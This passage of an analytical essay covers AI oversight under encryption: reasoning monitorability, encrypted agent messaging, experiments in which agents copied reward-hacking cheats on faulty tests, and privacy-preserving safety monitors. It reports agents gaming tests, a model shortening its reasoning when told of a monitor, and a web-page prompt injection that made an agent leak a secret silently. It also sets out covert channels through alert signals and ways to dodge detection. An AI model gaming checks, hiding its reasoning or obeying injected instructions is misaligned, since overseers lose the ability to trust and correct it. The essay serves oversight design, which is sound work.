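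Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and by then speaking for OpenAI's side, said that monitors which see both reasoning and actions still work reliably. This can be true even though they do worse than before, because nobody has set a level at which monitoring counts as good enough. The 2025 paper listed that level as an open question, and it still is. In January, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called for standard measurements and for developers to use them in deployment decisions (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI published its own measurements, then released the model with extra monitoring.

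### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even if no one tries to conceal anything. Anwar and colleagues summarise several years of experiments in which models left out something that had influenced their answer, justified a decision after making it, or exploited a flaw in a task without mentioning it. Reasoning that mentions no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model behaved well, although an admission of cheating is strong evidence that it cheated.

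Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. AISI tested Astra this way on mathematics problems, rated by how long a person needs to solve them. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the result expected from the model's general ability at five to nine minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. AISI also had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of how Astra behaves as an agent.

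Other designs reduce the need for text. With "recurrent depth", a model sends each token through some of its layers several times. A 60-layer model that runs all its layers eight times can do 480 steps before writing anything, instead of 60. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth. OpenAI believes this did little harm to monitoring and attributes the decline to greater intelligence, while the essay argues that the drop is too large for that to be the whole explanation. The disagreement is hard to settle from outside because researchers would need to study a version of Astra with the reasoning switched off, which OpenAI doesn't offer the public.

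More silent computation doesn't necessarily remove information from the written reasoning. The study of looped models tested small ones, including one with 1.4 billion parameters, at four, six and eight passes. On some tasks, the monitor that saw only actions got worse faster than the others as the number of passes increased. In the examples the researchers selected, the final answers became shorter and explained less, while the reasoning still named the cue. A few selected examples from a tiny model are weak evidence about Astra, but they suggest that customers who see only answers may lose information before the provider does.

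Some of the loss is reversible. Anwar and colleagues trained models to write reasoning that is more informative about what they go on to do. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i compares how likely its output is given its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, given the reasoning from all n attempts:

reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

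The reward is zero if the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, because the reasoning then carries no information about the output. The training uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to fool one. A second rule penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

On the model they had trained to be brief, this recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. They also tried it on a small model that had learned to pass a program's visible tests and fail the hidden ones without disclosing it. Recall for a monitor reading only the reasoning rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the second rule, recall reached 54.5%, but false alarms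 rose to 20.1%.

The lower recall may be preferable because it comes with far fewer false alarms. Suppose that one run in 100 involves cheating. Out of 10,000 runs, the monitor with both rules would catch 37 cheats and raise 386 false alarms. Without the second rule, it would catch 55 and raise about 1,990, so reviewers would have to read about three and a half times as many innocent runs for each cheat they found. The monitor would miss 63 of the 100 cheats with both rules and 45 without the second.

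### Letting overseers see more

The most useful step would be to give vetted evaluators the raw reasoning from their own tests. This would not reduce users' privacy, because the evaluators write the prompts, and it would help most with sandbagging, which is hardest to detect from actions alone. Evaluators embedded at a laboratory could read the reasoning without it leaving the building. They would also need enough time, as AISI's unfinished work on Astra shows. Reasoning from real use is more sensitive because it often restates what the user asked, so it needs the same protection as the prompt.

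To investigate an incident using a model's reasoning, someone has to have kept that reasoning in a form that someone else can open. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that OpenAI relied on chains of thought to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but those were OpenAI's own runs. A customer with ZDR could save the encrypted blocks and ask the provider to decrypt the relevant ones after an accident. The existing technology is nearly suited to this. Anthropic's signature lets the company check that Claude wrote a block and, on newer models, that the earlier conversation is unchanged, so a customer would have trouble passing off doctored evidence. The provider would have to keep old keys and agree to a procedure, and neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's offers one. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a customer, but that doesn't help investigate an accident that has already happened.

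Better summaries would help ordinary customers. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the model that writes them can drop a sentence that an investigator needs. These omissions add to those in the reasoning itself. If a model writes down the real reason for an action in 80% of cases, and the summary keeps it in 90% of those, the customer sees it in 72%. A provider could easily measure how much the summaries lose by running the same monitor on them and on the raw reasoning, and could publish the difference in recall.

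Auditing hidden token counts would help both customers and evaluators. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each request used, but customers who can't see the reasoning can't check the figure. An auditor could open a random sample of blocks, count the tokens and compare them with the invoices. Evaluators could use the same count to detect missing text, for example if a laboratory hands over 3,000 tokens of reasoning for a run it billed at 5,000. And since Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning when told about a monitor, a sudden fall in the count on similar tasks would be worth investigating, even for a customer who can't read the reasoning.

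## Encrypted channels between AI agents

A firm that can't read its agent's reasoning can usually still read the messages the agent exchanges with tools and other agents. Encryption can hide those messages from some overseers. Which overseers it affects depends on where the messages are decrypted and how many organisations share the work.

### How agents communicate

Agents usually operate other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. An agent sends a server a request, such as the name of a search tool and the words to search for, and the server returns the results. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

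Agents can pass work to each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. A year after the launch, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported live use in several industries. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that the two can then exchange messages and partial results until the first agent returns the finished work. They don't have to show each other their reasoning or tool calls, a principle that *Agent Communications toward Agentic AI at Edge* (2025) calls "opaque execution".

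Agents can also communicate without sending each other messages, by reading and editing the same files or code repository. Some agents use ordinary chat apps. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that people can reach by text message, Slack or Teams and connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

### Who can read a purchase

Suppose a hotel group's agent is buying 5,000 towels from a textile firm's agent. The hotel group's manager sets a maximum of $9 a towel, and the textile firm's manager sets a minimum of $6.50. The two firms rent their models from different providers. The hotel group's agent offers $6. The textile firm's agent checks its stock database through MCP and asks for $8, and they settle on $7.25.

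With ordinary transport encryption, this is what each party can read:

| Party | Can read | Can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | Its own limit and tool calls; all messages between the agents | The $6.50 minimum; the stock check |
| Textile firm | Its own minimum and stock check; all messages between the agents | The $9 limit; the hotel's tool calls |
| Hotel's model provider | Whatever the hotel's agent sends to the model, including the limit and the seller's replies; the model's reasoning | The $6.50 minimum; the stock check |
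| Textile firm's model provider | Whatever the seller's agent sends to the model, including the minimum and the buyer's offers; the model's reasoning | The $9 limit; the hotel's tool calls |
| A gateway or broker that relays the messages | All messages between the agents | Both price limits, unless an agent reveals one |
| Network carrier | Which servers are communicating, when, and roughly how much | All of the text |

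Zero retention or sealed servers would reduce what the model providers can see. If both firms used the same provider, that provider would process both price limits, though under separate accounts.

A2A's guidance for companies requires encrypted web connections in live use and recommends detailed logs on both sides. The agents can attach a shared trace identifier to each request, which lets an investigator match an entry in the hotel's log to one in the textile firm's. If both firms follow the guidance and cooperate, transport encryption hides very little from overseers.

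End-to-end encryption changes only what the gateway can see. The gateway can still tell which agents are communicating, when, and how much they send, but it can no longer read the messages. The two firms can still read everything they could before, and so can their model providers, because a hosted model needs readable text. To hide the negotiation from the model providers too, the firms would have to use sealed servers or run the models themselves.

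When several organisations share a task, there may be no overseer who can see all of it, even without end-to-end encryption. Suppose the textile firm's agent orders the towels from a factory's agent, and the hotel then cancels. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* gives the example of a misaligned system that continues to act after being told to stop. If the textile firm's agent did this, the hotel's log would show the cancellation and the factory's log would show the continuing orders. Only the textile firm would have both records, and it might not want to share them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, notes that the protocol does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process.

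### Encrypted messaging for agents

Developers proposed several end-to-end encrypted systems in 2026, most of them still drafts:

- AGNTCY (2026) released version 1 of SLIM in February. It carries messages for protocols such as A2A and also supports groups of agents.
- Voidly (2026) published a draft in March for a relay that forwards messages it can't read. Its aims include resistance to censorship.
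- Microsoft's *AgentMesh Wire Protocol* (2026), a draft from April, adapts the encryption that Signal uses to conversations between two agents.
- Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, proposed an extension to A2A. The latest draft dates from August, and an open-source version runs on a small public network.

Companies also offer encrypted channels between AI agents. Hashgraph Online's *Building End-to-End Encrypted Agent Conversations with Registry Broker* describes a broker that stores messages it cannot read. XMTP markets its network for agents that negotiate prices or exchange sensitive documents, "with no platform in the middle".

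Microsoft's design encrypts each message with its own key, which the software discards after use. Someone who steals an agent's current keys therefore can't decrypt its past messages, and neither can an investigator who obtains those keys. If neither firm saves the readable text, a copy of the encrypted traffic is useless as evidence.

### Why firms want encryption

Trade secrets are one reason to encrypt messages between agents. A broker serving several hotel groups, or an intruder in the broker's systems, could learn what each group pays for towels. Agents also carry passwords, medical records and financial data. Chapman argues that transport encryption isn't enough when the two sides are independent and their messages are confidential, because any gateway, broker or hosting company that ends the encrypted connection can read them.

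Firms also need protection against changes to their messages. Forough and colleagues warn that a compromised cloud operator could silently alter a tool's results on their way to an agent. An intruder could change a price or insert an instruction to send the payment elsewhere. With end-to-end encryption, the receiving agent rejects messages altered in transit.

Encrypting a channel doesn't prevent an attack by someone who is allowed to send messages through it. In the EchoLeak attack of 2025, which Forough and colleagues describe, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. The email arrived through the normal channel, so encrypting that channel would not have stopped the attack.

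A digital signature lets the recipient detect tampering while leaving the message readable to a gateway. Chapman's draft allows agents to send signed messages unencrypted, unless the messages contain personal data or other confidential material and the agents can set up an encrypted session. Protecting trade secrets and personal data is therefore a much better reason to hide messages from a gateway than guarding against tampering.

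### How cheating spreads between agents

Overseers have reason to watch what agents show each other, because a model that behaves well alone can behave very differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents used six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

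Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent passed the faulty test, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

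The main results for gpt-5.6-luna come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

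Agents also cheated without an example. In new teams with an empty file, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file but not the sentence.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Agents may copy a cheat because they take a label marking it as accepted as permission, or because they learn from it how to pass a test that honest code can't. The results support both explanations, since acceptance greatly increased copying but rejection didn't stop it.

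The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for Claude models in general, as Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents also went on to cheat on new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

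Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

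The planted cheat can't explain all of this. Each network had 191 unplanted agents, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Most of those early cheaters therefore hadn't seen its code. A separate experiment suggests why they cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. The network comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because agents working on the same problem face the same temptation. The experiments that changed only the shared file are better evidence of copying. Cheating also depended on the problem, since no agent cheated on the second network problem in 3,055 attempts.

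Warnings worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the shared file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the shared file instead of the chat had almost no effect on cheating.

These were all programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None involved encryption or separate firms. But they show that testing one agent at a time isn't enough, because an evaluator who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen 7% cheating and might have missed the 94%. They also suggest that an overseer needs to read shared work promptly, since a log read a week later can't give a timely warning. A relay that handles only encrypted messages can't give one either,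 unless a participant alerts it.

### Restoring oversight

Several remedies remain possible under end-to-end encryption, but most need some cooperation between firms.

| Remedy | With end-to-end encryption | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logs at the endpoints | Work, because both ends have readable text | None for a firm's own log; consent or a legal order for the other firm's |
| Signed messages | Work | Both firms must support the same format |
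| Agent identifiers | Work, and relays need them for delivery | Someone must link each identifier to a responsible firm |
| Organisational gateways | Can read messages only if they hold the keys | None for the firm's own agents, but the other firm must accept the gateway as an endpoint |
| Rules for sharing logs | Work if someone kept readable logs | All the firms involved must follow them |

Endpoint logs are the simplest remedy, but a firm has to choose what to record. Microsoft's draft logs each message's sender, recipient, time and policy decision, but not its text. The policy check on incoming messages receives only a hash of the text, a fingerprint that can match exact copies of known messages. That wouldn't catch the behaviour Vaid observed, because every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote original code. Microsoft also acknowledges that the checks are applied to each message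 separately. A firm that wants to detect more could save the text itself, but this would create another store of secrets for thieves to target. Readable text can also carry hidden messages, so even a complete log may not reveal everything two agents communicated.

A log is weak evidence if its owner can rewrite it. To make changes detectable, software can include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one:

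hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. If someone changes or deletes an entry, every later fingerprint changes. If the two firms regularly exchange their latest fingerprints, neither can secretly change earlier entries. This doesn't help if a firm left something out of the log.

**Signed messages** help with disputes. In Chapman's design, the sender signs each message together with its purpose and, optionally, an expiry time. The hotel could later prove that the textile firm's agent had agreed to $7.25, even if the session had ended and the broker had kept nothing. But the hotel could withhold another message in which it changed the order. Chapman's draft also forbids recipients to keep a message's contents past its expiry unless the law requires it. This protects personal data, but the evidence may be gone by the time investigators arrive.

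**Agent identifiers** are often fingerprints of public keys, so an agent can prove that it holds the matching private key. A2A added signed agent cards in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Chapman points out that a key fingerprint doesn't prove which person or company controls the key. Someone whose agent is banned can create another key in moments, so enforcing a ban requires a registry that checks who is behind each agent.

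Identifiers also let an overseer trace contacts without reading messages. In the more clustered of Vaid's networks, a cheat that passed only between neighbours could reach at most 6 agents after one round, 18 after two and 36 after three. An overseer who knew of one cheater and could see who had contacted whom could warn those agents first. This would miss agents that started cheating on their own, as many apparently did.

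**Organisational gateways** can perform some checks without reading message bodies. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the request type and tool name in a header outside the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A bank's gateway could use this header to block a payment tool without reading the payment details. The server must reject a request if its header and body disagree, which makes it harder to disguise one tool as another. But a permitted tool can still receive a harmful instruction, and the gateway would need to read the body to detect it.

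*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu et al., 2026) describes a standard whose gateways can adapt messages between protocols. A gateway has to decrypt a message to translate its contents. Two firms can allow this by encrypting messages between their gateways instead of between their agents. Outside brokers then can't read the messages, but each firm can inspect its own agents' traffic. This seems a sensible default for businesses, since they have good reasons to supervise agents that spend their money. It suits private individuals less well, because they would have to trust whoever ran the gateway.

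Rules for **sharing logs after an incident** are the least developed remedy. Under A2A's guidance, both sides should keep logs, but neither has to hand them over. Firms could agree in their contracts to preserve the relevant entries as soon as one reports an incident, and to release only those with the affected task's trace identifier. A neutral investigator could compare both sides' entries, so the hotel wouldn't have to show the textile firm its price limit.

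Such rules matter more as more firms join a task. If each firm has usable logs and agrees to share them 80% of the time, independently of the others, an investigator gets the full record in 0.8ᵏ of cases involving k firms, which is 64% for two firms and 33% for five. The real figures could be lower, because the firm most responsible for an accident also has the most reason to refuse.

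## Automated review without human readers

Even complete logs don't help an investigator who isn't allowed to read them, and many businesses won't let any outsider read their prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to work around this by having software scan a customer's prompts and responses in a protected environment. If the software finds a problem, it sends a safety signal, a short predefined alert such as "hacking, high severity". The provider's staff may receive the signal, but they don't see the text that triggered it.

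Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says security teams have worked from indicators like this for a generation. Gogia considers the design feasible and expects verification to be the difficult part. Customers want proof that only the signal gets out, while overseers need to know how often the signal is right and can't check by reading the transcripts.

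### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026 and published a white paper on 22 September. As OpenAI described it in August, the system works roughly like this:

1. A customer's software sends a request to the model, and the existing classifiers check that request by itself, as they do under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR).
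2. The prompt and response go into storage. The customer can supply the storage or use OpenAI's, with encryption keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, or an agent that strays from what the user wanted.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
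5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take action. The customer investigates in its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal or to help with an investigation.

The text is kept after the request ends, even though the arrangement still has "zero data retention" in its name. The customer keeps a readable copy instead of OpenAI. Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

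By December 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation described two versions. "ZDR with PSP" requires the customer to set up its own storage. "Private Retention with PSP", formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps the text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and to put that customer on Private Retention. For severe risks, it can still use Safety Retention, under which its staff may read flagged text.

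The documentation and the August announcement don't quite match on who can decrypt the text. In August OpenAI wrote that its staff would have no copy of the keys. The documentation rules out human review of Private Retention logs "unless required by applicable law", an exception that would be pointless if nobody at OpenAI could ever open them. The exception may refer only to suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review in every version. If it is broader, a court order could defeat the protection.

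Private Retention may also store less than the name suggests. The documentation mentions keeping flagged content and a sample of requests. If the sample is 10%, it would include only about three of the 29 weakly suspicious requests needed to make misuse more likely than not in the earlier example. Three such requests multiply the odds of misuse by only 3.4. Sampling protects privacy and saves money, but it weakens cross-session detection, which is the reason for storing the text.

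Private Safety Processing doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Private Retention works with OpenAI's main text interfaces but not with image generation or live voice.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September to replace its unpopular 30-day rule. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account, for example in Amazon S3, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop hacking or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials. They send any flags straight to the customer, whose own staff review them. One bank quoted in the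 announcement says it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection".

A customer can adopt customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately, so a firm that chooses only the storage option has presumably not excluded human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and reading the data and for "egress", meaning data that leaves its network. The egress fees suggest that at least some of the analysis takes place outside the customer's account. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that the monitoring is done by "automated systems we provide to you", without saying where they run.

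EFS was still reaching customers in phases in December. The sign-up form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee access.

| | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic, EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Storage that the customer controls | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
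| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, according to the August announcement | The customer, if it chooses this |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who gets an alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The same | The customer; the announcement doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic |
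| Who can act on it | Both | Both | The customer's staff first; Anthropic still controls access to its models |
| Main exception | People review suspected child abuse images | The same, plus any review the law requires | Human review remains possible unless the customer opts for full automation |

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. A week later, Anthropic announced that flags under EFS would go straight to the customer. It did not mention receiving a copy itself, while OpenAI receives a category and severity.

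### Software that can read the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which predates OpenAI's white paper, objects that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises. The provider's software has to decrypt encrypted text to scan it, wherever the text is stored.

When customers hold their own encryption keys, they normally keep them in a key service in their cloud account and let the provider's software use them. Customers can see each use and withdraw permission, which gives them considerably more control than a contract does. But while the permission lasts, anyone who can alter the software can alter what happens to the text.

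The obvious fix is to run the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and have the customer's key service check the software's fingerprint by remote attestation before releasing the key. OpenAI is at least considering this approach. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who heads its Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and give better guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems: where to draw the trust boundary, how to handle appeals and incidents, and how to update the software.

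Attackers change their methods, so a monitor soon becomes useless if nobody updates it. But someone has to inspect each new version, which means 52 inspections a year if the provider updates the monitor weekly. A customer that automatically approves each new version's fingerprint can still prove which version ran, but doesn't know what that version does.

Inspection is also hard to reconcile with keeping the detection rules secret. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticises both companies for not disclosing what counts as "unsafe" and for publishing no independent audit. The complaint about audits is stronger, because an attacker who knew the exact criteria could stay just below the threshold. An auditor could inspect the rules in confidence and publish only a verdict and the fingerprint of the version it examined.

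### Classifiers in sealed consumer services

The sealed services from WhatsApp, Google and Apple already put software between the user's text and the company, so they could run similar monitors. But alerts would be much less useful to a consumer service that hides its users' identities. Unlike a bank, an anonymous person summarising messages has no security team to receive an alert and no contract that identifies them as the customer.

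When no human can read the conversations, the classifier can still refuse a request, show a helpline number or increase a preset counter by one. If the counter for biological weapons jumps after an update, engineers learn that something has changed, but not who is responsible. To find out, the company would have to let the classifier send out a signal that identifies the user. Users would then have an objection similar to the one against scanning on people's own phones, because the software would be reporting them to someone else.

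### How much a signal can give away

A short signal looks harmless, and one signal usually is. Suppose that a monitor can report 16 categories at 4 levels of severity, with "nothing found" as one of the combinations. That makes 64 possible signals, so a single review can reveal at most

log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits

With 64 possible signals, each review can transmit at most six bits, so 10,000 reviews can transmit at most 60,000 bits. A dishonest designer could assign one signal to each capital letter, small letter and digit, and the remaining two to a space and a full stop. Each review could then send out one character of a stored document. After 10,000 reviews, the monitor would have sent out about 1,700 words while sending only permitted categories and severities.

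An honest monitor reveals far less because it nearly always reports the same thing. The average information in a review is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of signal i. If 99.9% of reviews find nothing, and the other 0.1% are spread evenly over the remaining 63 signals, this comes to about 0.017 bits per review, or 174 bits over 10,000 reviews. That is only 29 characters in the code above. The gap between 174 and 60,000 depends entirely on what the software does, so a customer who can't inspect the software has to plan for the larger number.

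The same thing happens if the provider can change the questions, even if nobody intends to smuggle out text. A category could start out as "fraud" and, after an update, cover any discussion of a particular merger. Each answer would still fit the format. The timing of alerts also carries information. If an alert can arrive at any second of the day, the choice of second can convey up to another 16.4 bits.

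This is why a limit on each signal doesn't limit the total. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), which cites OpenAI's white paper, makes the same criticism of PSP. It notes that PSP limits what each review can disclose, and calls cumulative disclosure across repeated reviews an open issue.

One remedy is to cap the number of alerts. If the protected software allows at most ten alerts in 10,000 reviews, and releases them in a batch at the end to hide their timing, the total leakage can't exceed about 171 bits however the monitor behaves. This figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose which ten reviews raise an alert and which of the 63 signals each one sends. But attackers could use up the cap by setting off ten false alarms early in the month, then carry out the real attack. A batch released at the end of the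 month also arrives too late to stop an attack. Using fewer categories reduces leakage too, but tells the provider less about what went wrong.

### Recording every disclosure

In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany proposed a different remedy. Their system, CORDE, logs everything that leaves a TEE and lets the affected user read the log, instead of restricting how much leaves. They call the principle "confine or declare".

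1. The software inside the TEE marks everything derived from a user's prompt as belonging to that user, including summaries and search queries.
2. Before any of it leaves, the software sends a record to a log in a separate TEE. The record contains the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason.
3. The log adds the record to its permanent history and confirms that it has done so.
4. Only then does the software send the data, which must match the record.

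Much of the researchers' work went into making these steps hard to skip. Their library, written in the programming language Rust, gives recorded data a different type from unrecorded data. The functions that send data outside accept only the recorded type, and they can send each recorded item at most once. A separate checker looks for code that might bypass these functions by writing a user's data to a file or network connection.

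The provider operates the log, so it might also try to hide a record from the user. To prevent this, the log numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number, n, together with a random value that the user has just supplied. The user then checks that every record from 1 to n is present. The provider could still run two genuine logs, write the record it wants to hide in one, and show the user the other. To prevent this, CORDE gives each log its own key, and the user's device checks which log the model's software is using before sending a prompt.

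Shiina and colleagues demonstrated why this helps, using an agent that held a made-up secret its user had told it not to share. The user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention it, and the agent obeyed. Its reply contained only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request with the secret in it. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, and the researchers don't claim that it should.

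They also ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Each of the 13,402 tool requests that the outside servers received matched its own record in the log. Only 13% of the tasks succeeded, with or without CORDE, so the low rate was due to the model or the agent's setup.

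The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. Recording took an average of 0.8 seconds per task, and the model's computation took almost all the rest of the time. If a faster model finished the task in 15 seconds, the same delay would add about 5%, which many businesses would probably still accept. One log could handle around 880 records a second.

CORDE depends on working TEE hardware and on someone trustworthy reviewing the software. It also relies on the program that runs the model to keep users' data apart, because the Rust checks don't cover that. It doesn't address leaks through timing or what recipients do with the data afterwards. If the log loses too much of its protected state in a crash, users can no longer verify their old records, but they get an error rather than a false assurance. Above all, CORDE assumes that a provider won't do anything that leaves evidence for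 users to find.

That last assumption is weakest for the 64-signal code. The log would accurately record 10,000 categories and severities, but the customer would see a noisy monitor and not recognise the document encoded in its alerts. A sudden flood of alerts might prompt someone to look, but a slower leak might not. A cap and a log therefore work better together, because the cap limits how much a hidden code can send and the log lets a customer check whether the alerts sent made sense.

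### A false alarm that the provider can't check

Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and ten of them are misusing its models. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990. The provider receives about 109 alerts, of which nine are correct. All 109 might carry the same category and severity, in which case the provider can't tell which nine are correct without seeing the text that triggered them.

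Acting on such an alert is worthwhile only if

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of acting against an innocent customer

where p is the chance that the alert is correct. Here p is about 8%, so suspending the customer makes sense only if the harm prevented is more than 11 times the cost of a wrongful suspension. A planned biological attack would pass that test, but most attempted fraud wouldn't if the suspension shut down a bank's customer service.

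Defenders of the approach reply that the customer's staff are better reviewers. They know, for example, whether the person asking about network scanners is a security engineer hired to scan networks. Anthropic argues that a human reviewer is still useful for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, and that in regulated industries the reviewer needs to work for the customer. Lawyers, for example, can read their own privileged documents without seeking permission.

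Automated review without human readers is good for the customer whose text stays private, but less good for everyone else. A provider can't correct its monitor if it never learns which alarms were false, and a wrongly accused customer has to hand over the text it was protecting in order to appeal. Customers could at least return a one-word verdict on each alert, which would show the provider how often they thought the monitor was wrong. However, a customer that wanted fewer questions could dismiss every alert.

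CORDE uses an investigating AI inside the TEE. After the café leak, the user sent the provider a short summary with the secret removed, and the provider asked the investigator to read the stored conversation. It traced the leak to the instruction on the web page and left the secret out of its report. A similar investigator could review a disputed safety alert. It would need testing against hostile material first, because a suspect who wrote the stored text could include instructions for the investigator. The researchers told theirs to treat saved messages as evidence and not as instructions, but an AI may not obey such a warning. The agent in the café example leaked the secret despite a similar warning about tool results.

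### A customer that is the misuser

Under EFS, flags go to the customer. If the customer is a front company for criminals, the criminals learn that they have been flagged. PSP has the same problem, since customers receive full alerts while OpenAI receives only the category and severity. A customer could also rephrase a request until the alerts stopped, then use that wording for the real attack. CORDE can't delay notice to users either, because its log has to show them every record made so far.

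Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that only approved organisations can use them, and that a criminal group would struggle to pass for a large bank. Classifiers also still check each request as it arrives. Both safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, particularly as the arrangements spread beyond banks. Anthropic is working to support third-party products, which would put another company between Anthropic and the people typing the prompts.

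A customer that stores the evidence can also tamper with it. It might delete incriminating requests before the monitor reads them, or withdraw permission to use the key. A provider can easily notice that permission has been withdrawn and refuse further requests. To detect deletions, the provider could keep a fingerprint of each request when it arrives and have the monitor check that the stored text still matches. The fingerprint should include a secret random value so that someone holding the fingerprint can't use it to test guesses at short prompts. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

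OpenAI's arrangement is the better of the two because it alerts someone other than the suspect. For the most serious categories, the alert should probably go to the provider first and the customer later. Customers may well accept a delay for a few named categories if an outside auditor can confirm that the provider delays alerts only for those.

### Stolen credentials

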